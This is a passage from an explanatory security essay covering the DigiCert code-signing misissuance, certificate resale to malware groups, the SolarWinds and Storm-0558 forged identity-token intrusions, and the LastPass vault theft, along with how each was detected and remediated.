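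DigiCert reported the 2026 incident on Mozilla's bug tracker, and Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* quotes the report at length. On April 2, someone posing as a customer contacted the support team by chat and sent a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot but actually contained a screensaver file, which Windows runs like any other program. Security software blocked four attempts before a fifth succeeded, according to NewMaxx's (2026) summary of the report, *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise*.

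DigiCert found and isolated the infected computer within a day and concluded that it had contained the incident. But the same trick had infected a second support analyst's computer, which lacked the company's usual CrowdStrike security software. The investigators had not checked whether everyone who might have received the file had the software, and they did not find the second computer until April 14.

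Support analysts could view a customer's account as the customer saw it. This view did not let them place or change orders, but it showed initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved and the customer had not yet collected. Customers use these codes to set up hardware tokens for signing. DigiCert acknowledged that anyone with the code and an approved order could obtain the certificate.

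The intruders thus received genuine certificates in the customers' names, presumably using tokens of their own, and did not need to steal a customer's existing private key, break into the HSM or forge an approval. DigiCert had verified the customers' identities but delivered the certificates to the intruders. Its staff used a login method tied to their own devices, which is hard to defeat with a fake login page. This did not help because, as NewMaxx explains, the intruders were working from the analysts' devices.

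On April 5, outsiders began reporting malware signed with DigiCert certificates. DigiCert at first treated the reports as ordinary complaints about customers misusing their certificates. Expel, which had followed the group behind the malware for years, noticed that the group had started using DigiCert certificates, some of them in the names of companies that had previously held valid ones. Walton says that Expel reported this to DigiCert, which then identified the intrusion. DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher had pursued the matter, since it might otherwise have missed the second computer.

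By April 17 DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates. It tied 27 of them to the attackers, 11 through reports from outsiders and 16 through its own investigation. It revoked the other 33 as a precaution because it could not confirm that the customers controlled them. heise online's *After malware attack* counts 61 certificates in DigiCert's list, from organizations in 13 countries. The organizations include the computer maker Lenovo, the Chinese internet company Tencent and the German security firm DigiFors.

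DigiCert backdated each revocation to the day the certificate was issued. In the notation above, this makes r equal to a, so no signature can satisfy both conditions, and even timestamped malware becomes invalid wherever software checks revocation. Backdating by VeriSign would have invalidated years of legitimate Realtek signatures, but the certificates taken from DigiCert were new, and the rightful customers had probably never signed anything with them. Some of the 33 other customers may have had to sign programs again.

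DigiCert's short public notice, *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026), mentions "a limited number" of certificates and reports no evidence of broader impact. SANS, a security training organization, quotes the company as saying that few of the certificates had signed malware. That somewhat understates the problem, since outsiders had already linked 11 of the 27 certificates to malware. But DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of discovering the problem with it, far faster than in the Stuxnet case.

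According to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*, DigiCert afterwards hid the codes from analysts viewing a customer's account, restricted the file types people can send to support, and required multi-factor authentication for administrative work. Hiding the codes was probably the most important change, because it protects the codes even if an analyst opens another malicious file.

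On April 30 Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, began wrongly flagging two of DigiCert's root certificates as malware and removed them from some Windows computers. Those computers could no longer connect securely to websites that used DigiCert certificates. Microsoft corrected the error. heise online doubts that the error had anything to do with the theft, because the last stolen certificate had been revoked almost two weeks earlier.

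### The 75 certificates and where most of them came from

Some coverage made the theft look much larger than it was. The headline of Antipov (2026), *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, refers to 75 stolen DigiCert signatures, but the article says only that the attackers had used at least 75 certificates since 2024. That count comes from Cert Graveyard, a public database of certificates found on malware, and includes certificates from several CAs. At most 27 of the 75 can have come from the DigiCert intrusion, and perhaps only about 11 did.

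The group had other suppliers. In *Reading the certificate leaves*, Walton (2026) examined 115 certificates that two teams within GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese criminal organization, had used since 2024. One team's malware was signed with 77 of them and the other's with 38, and the two sets shared only four certificate names or serial numbers. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, held 2,616 files signed with these certificates, about 23 per certificate.

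Walton believes that the teams bought most of their certificates from a reseller who applied to CAs in the names of companies. Several applications to different CAs for the same company contained the same documents, which suggests a single applicant. Other criminals, some of them Russian, used certificates with the same company names, which is good evidence of a shared supplier, though Walton allows that the teams could themselves be the source. The count covers one organization's known malware, so it doesn't measure how common signed malware is overall.

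The CA/Browser Forum (2025) minutes describe two kinds of false applicant. Some set up a shell company and wait until it is old enough, for instance three years, to avoid extra checks. Others impersonate an existing company or take over a dormant company's records in a country where the official register has weak controls. Rogue Authority does not establish how the attackers got the certificate in the Norwegian chiropractic practice's name, but chiropractors seldom need to sign software, so impersonation seems more likely than a stolen key.

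A CA can respond more forcefully to a false identity than to a stolen key. If a certificate has only ever signed malware, the CA can backdate its revocation to the certificate's first day without harming a real publisher's customers. The CA can also search for other orders with the same contact details, and according to the minutes, one report sometimes leads to several revocations. But the company named on the certificate may not know the certificate exists, whereas a publisher whose key is stolen at least has a customer account and its own signing records to examine.

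In a second DigiCert breach, in the summer of 2026, someone accessed customers' contact details, passports, driver's licenses and utility bills, according to *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info* (Greig, 2026). The intruder could not issue certificates, and DigiCert knew of no misuse. But an impostor could use documents like these to apply to another CA for a certificate.

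### What studies have measured

*Certified Malware* by Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş (2017) was the first systematic measurement of this kind of abuse. They combined data from Symantec's antivirus customers with VirusTotal's scan results and found 325 signed malware samples. Of these, 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates, and the other 136 had malformed signatures. If a certificate had also signed harmless programs, they took this as a sign that someone had stolen the key from a real publisher. By this test, most of the certificates they classified were stolen.

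Kim, Kwon and Dumitraş also copied signatures from legitimate programs onto known ransomware. These signatures fail the hash check because they belong to different files, yet 34 antivirus products failed to flag at least some of the altered samples. This result is more worrying than the sample counts, since an attacker would not need to steal or buy a certificate. Antivirus products may well have improved since then.

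CAs had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates at the time. In a 2018 follow-up, *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues found that CAs took about 171 days on average to revoke a certificate after malware signed with it appeared. Sometimes the CA set the revocation date later than the malware's timestamp, so the malware's signature remained valid.

The more recent GoldenEyeDog data suggest that long delays still occur. Malware signed with a certificate issued on April 11, 2024 reached VirusTotal 15 days later. Another group used the same certificate on April 8, 2025, two days before it expired, and apparently nobody had revoked it. One case cannot establish the average delay. DigiCert responded much faster in 2026, but by then it knew that its own systems were the source.

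The two bodies of evidence also differ on how criminals get certificates. The 2017 study pointed mainly to stolen keys, while Walton describes resale as the main source for years and cites research from 2018. This difference may be due as much to the samples as to a change in criminal practice. Either way, criminals had a practical alternative to stealing publishers' keys even before the rules on storing keys became stricter.

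### The hardware rule of 2023

Since June 1, 2023, industry rules have required publishers to keep the private key for any newly issued code-signing certificate in certified hardware, such as a USB token or an HSM, including one run by a cloud service. Before then, the requirement applied only to EV certificates, and publishers could store the keys for ordinary certificates in files.

The rule makes thefts like those at Bit9 and Nvidia much harder, but it took effect gradually. Certificates could last 39 months at the time, so one issued in late May 2023 with its key in a file could remain valid until August 2026. The rule would not have prevented the misuse at Adobe, where the key was already in an HSM and the intruders controlled a machine that could request signatures.

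The hardware requirement also doesn't help if the wrong person receives the certificate. An impostor who passes a CA's checks can use a compliant token, and DigiCert's intruders evidently satisfied the requirement too. The rule protects a key from theft after the customer has it, so criminals have more reason to attack the earlier steps, when the CA checks an applicant and delivers the certificate.

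CAs have since shortened the lifetime of new certificates as well. DigiCert cut the validity of its public code-signing certificates from 39 months to 459 days in February 2026, according to its *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates*. This reduces how long a thief can keep signing with a stolen key if nobody notices the theft. It should have less effect on resellers because, according to the CA/Browser Forum minutes, most abuse already involves one-year certificates and almost none involves three-year ones.

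## SolarWinds, 2020, and Microsoft, 2023: forged identity tokens

In 2020 Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into Orion, a monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds, before the company signed the software. They used the code to enter the networks of organizations that ran Orion. In some of those networks, the intruders copied the key that signs identity tokens, which services use to identify a logged-in user. They could then log in to the organization's cloud services as any employee. In 2023 a Chinese group forged tokens with a single Microsoft key that could open mailboxes at organizations around the world.

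### How SolarWinds came to sign a malicious update

Customers use Orion to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, says that federal agencies used Orion widely and that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) was inside SolarWinds' own network as early as January 2019.

SolarWinds could not determine how the intruders got in. In *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, it listed three likely ways: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or a deceptive message to an employee. Investigators found that the intruders had compromised credentials and studied the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they first tested whether they could add code to Orion. Microsoft later examined two Orion files from that month and found added code that did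 nothing malicious.

A programmer might have noticed a change to Orion's stored source code, so the intruders altered the code only on the build server, which turned it into the finished program, and only while a build was running. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, explains the method in *SUNSPOT*. A hidden program checked every second whether the server had started building Orion. If it had, the program replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor, code that lets an outsider control the computer it runs on. The program restored the original file when the build finished, so anyone who later read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

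A failed build would have led SolarWinds' programmers to investigate, so the intruders took precautions. Their program replaced the file only if its hash matched the version they had prepared for. They surrounded the added code with instructions that kept warnings about it out of the build logs. They also built in a way to stop the program without leaving a file half replaced.

SolarWinds then signed the finished product as usual. CRN's *Feds* reports that, according to CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, the malicious code was signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate. The intruders did not need to steal the signing key, and a customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds.

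SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. If an intruder tampered with one build, it wouldn't match the other two. This is a good defense against the kind of attack used in 2020, but it would miss malicious code in the stored source files, because all three builds would include it.

### From 18,000 downloads to about 100 victims

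SolarWinds released the malicious updates between March and June 2020. Once a customer installed one, the backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks. It then checked that it was on a real organization's network, not a researcher's test machine, and contacted a server the intruders controlled. It used a different internet address for each network, and Microsoft explains that the intruders could pick the organizations they wanted to pursue and leave the others for later.

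In December, SolarWinds disclosed that fewer than 18,000 customers had downloaded a compromised update, as Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update, though some of the press treated the larger figure as the number of organizations hacked. Some customers had never installed the update, and others had installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact anyone. For the rest, SolarWinds examined a sample of domain name system records, which showed that very few of their servers had exchanged messages with the intruders.

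The government's count was similar to that of SolarWinds, which had an interest in a low number and was later sued by the Securities and Exchange Commission over what it had told investors about its security. Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, said in February 2021 that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021). SecurityWeek notes that earlier reports had suggested more than 250 organizations. The government's total may be slightly above SolarWinds' estimate because it also included victims that the intruders entered without using Orion.

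The agencies included the Treasury and Commerce departments. The Washington Times (2021) also names Homeland Security, Justice and parts of the Pentagon, but lists them among the 18,000 affected customers, so the article does not show how far the intruders got into each one. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued with the FBI and other agencies, called the campaign an effort to gather intelligence.

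One of the companies was the security firm FireEye, which found intruders in its own network in November 2020 and later alerted SolarWinds, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). Krebs on Security's *U.S. Treasury, Commerce Depts. Hacked Through SolarWinds Compromise* (2020) quotes FireEye as saying the other victims included consulting, technology, telecommunications and extractive companies on three continents and in the Middle East. According to Bing's *White House cyber adviser says it will take several months* (2021), Neuberger said the intruders had breached some of the technology companies to reach other victims. A technology company harmed by a supplier's failure could therefore become a source of harm to its own customers.

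### How federated login works

An organization that rents its email from a cloud provider could give every employee a separate password for it. Many prefer federated login, in which the organization's own server checks the employee and the cloud service accepts the result. With Microsoft's products, this server runs a program called Active Directory Federation Services. A login goes roughly as follows:

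1. In advance, an administrator creates a key pair on the organization's login server and registers the public key with the cloud service.
2. An employee tries to open a mailbox, and the cloud service sends the employee's browser to the organization's login server.
3. The login server checks the employee's password and, if the organization requires one, a second factor such as a code from a phone.
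4. The server writes a token that states who the employee is and how long the token is valid, then signs it with the private key.
5. The browser delivers the token to the cloud service, which checks the signature with the registered public key and opens the mailbox.

The arrangement lets employees use one password for many services without sharing it with the cloud provider. When someone leaves, the organization can close one account on its own server.

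If m is the statement in the token, s the signature and t the current time, the cloud service accepts the login when

s is a valid signature on m, and t is before the expiry time given in m.

Neither condition mentions a password. The service relies on the organization's server to have checked it before signing.

### What a stolen token-signing key allows

Someone who copies the private key can write the statement m, sign it and go straight to step 5. The statement can name any employee, including an administrator. According to Microsoft, the forger can also choose how long the token stays valid and use it at every service the organization has set up to accept this key, whichever company runs the service.

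The forger doesn't need a second factor either. Microsoft explains that the cloud service treats a correctly signed token as proof that the login server has already asked for one. The forger can also work from any computer, without going through the victim's network again.

Changing an employee's password affects only step 3, which the forger skips. An organization could replace all its passwords and issue new phones to everyone, and its cloud services would still accept the forged tokens until an administrator replaced the old public key in those services. A thief with a stolen RSA seed, by contrast, still needed the employee's PIN or password.

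Orion was a good starting point for reaching this key because a program that monitors a network needs access to most of it. According to CRN, CISA said that administrators commonly gave Orion extensive privileges and that it typically used many highly privileged accounts. An intruder who controlled the Orion server could look for passwords there, use them to log in to other machines, and continue until one of the stolen accounts had administrator rights on the login server. RSA's intruders had moved between machines in much the same way in 2011.

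The token-signing key was usually stored on the login server. Microsoft said that anyone with administrator rights on that server could read the key from storage or memory, and it advised organizations to consider keeping the key in special hardware. If they had done so, the intruders could presumably have forged signatures only while they controlled the server, as with DigiNotar's keys.

In some intrusions, the intruders used administrator rights over an organization's cloud account rather than a stolen signing key. They could register their own public key as one the service should accept. They also added their own passwords or keys to existing applications that had permission to read mail, such as archiving programs. Their reading then looked like the application's normal activity and would continue even after the organization replaced its token-signing key. Many of the mailboxes they read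 belonged to important IT and security staff, perhaps because the intruders wanted to know whether anyone had noticed them.

### How to find a forged login

The cloud service cannot distinguish a forged token from a genuine one by its signature. But a genuine federated login leaves two records, one on the organization's server when it issues the token and another at the cloud service when it accepts it. A forged token leaves only the cloud service's record. If A is the set of logins that the cloud service accepted and B the set that the organization's server issued tokens for, the suspicious logins are

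A \ B,

meaning those in A that are missing from B. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* recommends this comparison. It also advises organizations to look for unusually long token lifetimes and for signs that someone has exported the signing key from the server.

The comparison works only for periods when both sets of records exist. Microsoft's standard business licenses kept audit records for 90 days and a more expensive license kept them for a year, but upgrading after an attack did not recover older records. An organization with the standard license that began its search in mid-December 2020, when the campaign became public, had audit records only from mid-September onward, although the malicious updates had started going out in March. GAO found that some agencies had preserved much less evidence than others, which limited what investigators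 could learn.

As at DigiNotar, intruders with administrator rights could also alter the server's own records, perhaps even adding false entries to match their forged tokens.

To detect future forgeries, CISA also suggested that an organization have its server add an unusual element to each token and look for tokens that lack it. A forger who has only the key might not know to include this element, but one who has studied a genuine token could copy it.

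### Getting the intruders out

To recover, an organization had to replace the token-signing key, but intruders who still had administrator rights on the login server could copy the new one. CISA therefore advised organizations to regain administrative control before they restored anything, and warned that this was difficult and required several kinds of expertise.

Microsoft recommended isolating affected login servers as well as replacing the key. The organization also had to search its cloud settings for keys and application credentials that the intruders had added, because any one of these could let them back in. It needed new passwords too, since the intruders had collected passwords as they moved through the network, but changing passwords did not block tokens forged with the old key.

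The government gave each of the nine compromised federal agencies a list of tasks, then required an independent review to confirm that the intruders were gone. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021), an official said on March 12 that most agencies had completed the review and the rest would finish by the end of the month, more than three months after the campaign became public. The reviews give some assurance, but reviewers who lacked old records could not reconstruct everything the intruders had changed.

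In *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory M365 Compromise*, CISA told other agencies not to assume they were safe just because they had never run an affected version of Orion. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes cases in which investigators saw the same abuse of tokens but found no affected copy of Orion. The intruders had entered some networks by misusing legitimate accounts, and CISA was investigating whether they had guessed passwords elsewhere, sometimes by trying a few common ones on many accounts. The name "the SolarWinds hack" is therefore slightly misleading, because Orion was the intruders' most efficient way in but they could reach a token-signing key without it.

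### A Microsoft key from 2016

In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. The main account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that studied major security failures, and Microsoft cooperated with its review.

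Storm-0558 broke into accounts at 22 organizations and into 503 personal accounts of people connected to them. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Congressman Don Bacon and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Many of the officials worked on relations with China, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to visit Beijing. The group also read mail at three think tanks and at government bodies in other countries.

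The attackers had a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail accounts. They had not stolen anything from these organizations' own servers. The key should have stopped working before 2023 and should never have worked for a government department.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys for business accounts automatically, but it replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It planned to automate the consumer system too, but had not done so by the time of the intrusion, and it had no alert to warn staff about aging keys. The key was no longer supposed to sign new tokens, but Microsoft's services still accepted tokens signed with it, so a thief could still use it to forge working tokens.

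The key worked for business accounts because of an error in how software checked tokens. Customers had asked for a single internet address from which their programs could fetch the public keys for both kinds of account, and Microsoft provided one. But it had not adequately updated the software that it and its partners used to check tokens, so that software did not keep the two groups of keys apart. If C is the set of consumer keys and E the set of business keys, a business mailbox should have accepted only signatures made with a key in E. For email, the software accepted any key in

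C ∪ E,

which is both sets together. The mathematics of the signature check was sound, and the check confirmed that Microsoft's key had signed the token. It failed to ask whether that key had any authority over the account. Browsers have a similar weakness by design, since they let any certificate authority vouch for almost any website.

The stolen key was enough to access the 503 personal accounts, but access to the 22 organizations also depended on the error in checking logins. With both, Storm-0558 could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The key could also have opened other applications that accepted consumer logins or had the same flaw in checking them. Microsoft told the Board it was confident, based on extensive logs and direct tracking of the group, that Storm-0558 had used the key only for email.

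### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, 2023. The next day, a Friday, a rule they called "Big Yellow Taxi" produced several alerts. The rule used a log of each time a person or program opened mail. Staff had used this log to list the applications that normally opened the department's mailboxes, and the rule raised an alert when the pattern changed. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

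State could do this because it had bought a more expensive license that included the log. Few if any of the other victims had. On June 23, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that Commerce was also a victim and switched on the extra logging, but the new logs could not show what had already happened. The log was also very large, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations examined it in detail. State had three years of experience with odd mailbox access and staff who could write their own detection rules.

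CISA did not have the stolen key, so it later used legitimately obtained tokens to reproduce the intruders' method of downloading email. It concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. The log is therefore a strong defense against the same kind of attack, but only for organizations that have it and read it.

Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over employees' devices. On its advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, which turned out to be pointless. On June 26, ten days after opening its investigation, Microsoft found that the intruders' tokens had not come from its own login system and were signed with the 2016 key. Nobody could have found the cause by examining a single victim's network.

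In late June, Microsoft invalidated the key and cleared stored copies from its systems. Storm-0558 almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that its tokens no longer worked. Microsoft's own system had no reason to sign with the retired key, so investigators could treat every new signature from it as a forgery, which made the victims easier to identify. This is harder when a current key is stolen, because the same key signs both genuine and forged tokens. However, Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun before the published date of May 15.

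### How the key got out

When the Board finished its report in March 2024, nobody had established how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who took the key when Microsoft created it and a quantum computer able to calculate it from the public key.

In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, though it had never found a dump containing the key. According to Microsoft's explanation, a signing system crashed in April 2021, the dump included the key by mistake, and staff moved the dump to a less protected network to study the fault. Storm-0558 then found the key there through an engineer's account. Microsoft had shown only that such an accident was possible. It corrected the explanation in March 2024 but still considered some operational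 error of this kind the leading hypothesis.

Some circumstantial evidence supports it. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, after compromising the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft gave the engineer access to its network without noticing that the device was compromised. The group then looked for documents about how Microsoft managed logins and identities. Microsoft linked this intrusion to the one in 2023 largely because it knew of no other time that the group had been in its network. That makes the connection plausible, but it does not show that the group found a key during the 2021 intrusion.

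If Microsoft doesn't know how the key got out, it can't be sure that it has closed the route or that no other keys got out the same way. eMudhra was in a similar position with the eight RSA keys, but it knew of no misuse, while someone had certainly used Microsoft's key.

The Board also reports a possible link to the 2011 theft of SecurID seeds from RSA. After the 2023 intrusion became public, Google's threat analysts connected at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 with the group behind the RSA theft and Operation Aurora, a series of intrusions at Google and other companies in 2009. This is hard to reconcile with the attribution of the RSA theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, although both could be right if two groups were inside RSA at once, as its former executives believed. In its summary, the Board presents the link more firmly than the evidence it describes supports, and it does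 not explain how Google made the connection.

### The Review Board's findings

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The case for the first conclusion is very strong, because ordinary maintenance would have prevented or limited the intrusion. If Microsoft had kept replacing consumer keys, by hand or automatically, or had set an alert for old ones, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If its software had kept consumer and business keys apart, the State and Commerce departments would not have lost any email from their business accounts.

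To support the broader criticism, the Cyber Safety Review Board compared Microsoft with other large cloud providers. Google had redesigned its login system after Operation Aurora. Where possible, it records each token it issues in a database, so it can reject one it did not issue even if the signature is valid. This is the same check that CISA recommended to the SolarWinds victims, but done at login instead of months later. It does not work for outside companies' services that rely on the provider's logins. Oracle reduced what a thief could do with one key by requiring each customer to have its own key pair, and Amazon did so by signing individual requests with narrowly limited keys.

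The Board learned of these practices mainly from the providers, which competed with Microsoft and had good reason to present their systems well. Its report does not describe any independent tests of the practices. But the Board could show that better designs existed even if the competitors' systems were imperfect, and Microsoft's own business system already replaced its keys automatically.

The Board's judgment about culture also rested on events outside this intrusion. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group had entered its corporate email accounts. The US government had attributed that group to the SVR, the service that attacked SolarWinds. The Board thought this showed that Microsoft had still not given security enough priority. That seems a fair criticism of the company, though a second break-in by a different and very capable group is weak evidence of how it looked after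 signing keys.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers replace keys frequently and automatically, for instance every month, keep them in isolated systems, and give customers basic security logs at no extra charge. Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board, was more positive about Microsoft's later work. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), he credited the company with significant effort to clear out old technology and improve its basic security, and mentioned its Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft had announced in November 2023, before the Board published its findings. Joyce was describing Microsoft's effort, which outsiders can observe more easily than whether the keys are now safe.

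### Many keys or one

In the 2020 campaign, each organization held its own token-signing key. To forge tokens for each one, the intruders had to get into its network, obtain administrator rights and copy the key, or change the settings in its cloud account. In 2023, Storm-0558 needed only one key, held by Microsoft, to forge tokens for all 22 organizations, and did not have to enter any of their networks.

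Storm-0558's campaign, which relied on one key, nevertheless had fewer known victims than the SolarWinds campaign. Microsoft believed the group had restricted itself, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of being noticed. Spies have reason to do this, but a group that wanted to cause disruption might have used the same key against thousands of organizations before anyone could respond.

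The keys in the 2020 campaign were also less independent than they seemed. Different organizations held them, but many had given Orion broad access to their networks, so an intruder in SolarWinds' build server had a path toward many keys at once. Organizations that hold their own keys still depend on suppliers whose programs run with high privileges on the same networks.

Holding the key gave an organization a better chance of finding forgeries, because its own server recorded the tokens it issued. Microsoft's customers in 2023 had no such record. They could only look for strange behavior in their mailboxes, and most had not bought the optional log they needed to do so.

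Recovery was easier in 2023, when only one key was involved. Once Microsoft knew the cause, it could block the forged tokens for every customer by invalidating that key and clearing the stored copies. After the 2020 campaign, each victim had to regain control of its network and replace its own key, and any that did this badly could remain exposed after the others had recovered.

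## LastPass, 2022: stolen password vaults and the limits of encryption

LastPass stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, and each customer opens their vault with a master password that the company never receives. No single key opens every vault, so an intruder could not use one stolen key to reach many customers' data, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft. But in August and September 2022 an intruder copied a backup of the vaults, and has been able to guess at the master passwords ever since.

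The fullest account of the theft is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom. The ICO fined LastPass's British company £1,228,283 in November 2025. It relied heavily on letters from LastPass's lawyers and considered only UK customers with personal or family accounts.

### How a master password becomes a key

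The customer's own device encrypts the passwords in the vault before sending them to LastPass. It calculates the key from the master password with a method called PBKDF2, which repeats a hash function H for a chosen number of rounds, n:

U₁ = H(password, email address)

U₂ = H(password, U₁)

and so on, up to

Uₙ = H(password, Uₙ₋₁).

The device then combines U₁ to Uₙ into a 256-bit key. Each round needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut. A customer who types the right password hardly notices the delay, but a thief has to run all n rounds for every guess. Two customers with the same password get different keys because their email addresses differ, so the thief also has to repeat the work for every vault.

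When a customer logs in, the device hashes the key once more and sends the result to LastPass, which compares it with the one stored at registration. LastPass cannot work backwards from this result to the key or the master password.

LastPass and its competitors call this "zero-knowledge" encryption, by which they mean only that they cannot read what is in the vault. *Zero Knowledge (About) Encryption* (Scarlata, Torrisi et al., 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, points out that cryptographers already use the term for something else. The Hacker News (2026) confused the two meanings when it explained the companies' product as a way of proving that one knows a secret.

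In 2022, LastPass did not encrypt the addresses of the websites for which customers had saved passwords, so the company and anyone who got into its database could read them.

### From a developer's laptop to an engineer's home computer

LastPass kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud storage. Reading them required an access key to open the storage and a storage key to decrypt the files. LastPass kept an encrypted copy of the storage key with its source code. The key to decrypt that copy was kept separately, in the LastPass vaults of four senior employees, so an intruder had to break into at least two places to read the backups.

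On August 11, 2022, Amazon's monitoring service raised an alert because a LastPass employee's account had tried to run commands it had no permission to use. An intruder had taken over a software developer's company laptop. The intruder got into the development systems by following the developer's login after the developer had completed the multi-factor check, then copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. These included some company passwords in readable form and the encrypted storage key.

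LastPass never found out how the intruder got into the laptop. The intruder had tampered with the evidence, and a scheduled operating system upgrade coincided with the attack.

No customer data had leaked yet. LastPass replaced the passwords that had been readable and, between August 16 and 18, the access keys to the Amazon storage. It believed the storage key was safe because the intruder had only an encrypted copy of it.

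But on August 12, the day after the alert, an intruder had also broken into the home computer of one of the four senior employees, an engineer in the United States. The engineer was running a version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music, that had a serious, publicly known flaw. The intruder used the flaw to install a keylogger, which records what a person types, and captured the engineer's master password.

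The engineer also used this computer to open a business vault. LastPass let employees link their business vault to a free personal one, and many did, so that a single master password opened both. Logging in also required a temporary code, but the intruder bypassed this step with a stolen cookie that marked the computer as a trusted device.

On August 20 the intruder exported everything in the engineer's business vault, including an access key to the storage and the unlocking key. LastPass had finished replacing the access keys two days earlier, but the vault evidently contained the new one, so this did not help. With the storage key from the source code, the intruder now had everything needed to read the backups and went on copying them until September 22. LastPass also replaced the storage key during its six-week rebuild of the affected systems. That may have ended the copying, though the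 ICO does not connect the two.

LastPass's encryption, however strong, could not protect the engineer's vault, because a keylogger records the master password before the software hashes it. Nor would it protect any customer whose computer an intruder controls.

The ICO had no proof that the same people carried out both break-ins. However, the unlocking key would have been little use without the source code from the developer's laptop, so probably either one group carried out both or two groups cooperated.

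### The regulator's findings and the penalty

The ICO found that LastPass had broken the law both by letting senior employees open business vaults on their own devices and by letting them link those vaults to personal ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had advised since 2019 that nobody should be able to reach work passwords from a home vault.

The case about personal devices is the stronger of the two. LastPass could have allowed only approved software on a company computer, which presumably would not have included Plex. The ICO conceded that this would have reduced the risk but not removed it, since the developer in the first break-in was using a company laptop. It also conceded that separate master passwords might not have stopped the intruder, who could have waited for the engineer to type the one for the business vault. The engineer used the computer for work, so the wait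 might have been short.

In May 2023, LastPass forbade its employees to link their vaults. It still lets business customers decide for themselves, and their administrators can recommend or require linking.

The intruder obtained readable email and IP addresses for 1,631,410 UK customers, along with 248,407 telephone numbers, 159,809 names and 118,103 physical addresses. The backups also contained encrypted vault data belonging to 1,216,107 of these customers. The website addresses in those vaults were readable, which can reveal where a person banks or whether they own cryptocurrency. A thief could use them to write a convincing phishing email or to decide which vaults to attack first.

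The ICO rated the infringements as low in seriousness. It started from the legal maximum of 4% of the corporate group's annual turnover, took 5% of that, and then reduced the result by 30%:

fine = turnover × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.7,

which is 0.14% of turnover. This comes to about 75 pence for each affected customer. In May 2025 the ICO had proposed a fine of £2,696,745. The final figure was also far below the £14 million that the same regulator imposed on the outsourcing company Capita that year, according to a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

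The ICO was lenient in large part because the vaults were encrypted. It left all 1.2 million of them out of its assessment of seriousness because it concluded that the thief could not use their contents. That is reasonable for vaults with master passwords that nobody could guess, but too generous for all 1.2 million.

### How long a guess takes

To test a guess, the thief calculates the key from the guessed password and the customer's email address, which was in the stolen data, and tries to decrypt an entry in the vault. The wrong key produces gibberish. If there are N equally likely passwords, the thief will need about N/2 guesses on average. For a machine that computes R rounds a second, the expected time is

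T = N × n / 2R.

Suppose R is 10 billion, which is roughly what one high-end graphics card can manage. The card can then test two million passwords a second against a vault with 5,000 rounds, about 100,000 a second at 100,100 rounds, and about 17,000 a second at 600,000. These are the expected times for three kinds of master password:

| Master password | N | 5,000 rounds | 100,100 rounds | 600,000 rounds |
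|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of a billion common choices | 10⁹ | 4 minutes | 83 minutes | 8 hours |
| Eight random lowercase letters and digits | 2.8 × 10¹² | 8 days | 5 months | 2.7 years |
| Five random words from a list of 7,776 | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 225,000 years | 4.5 million years | 27 million years |

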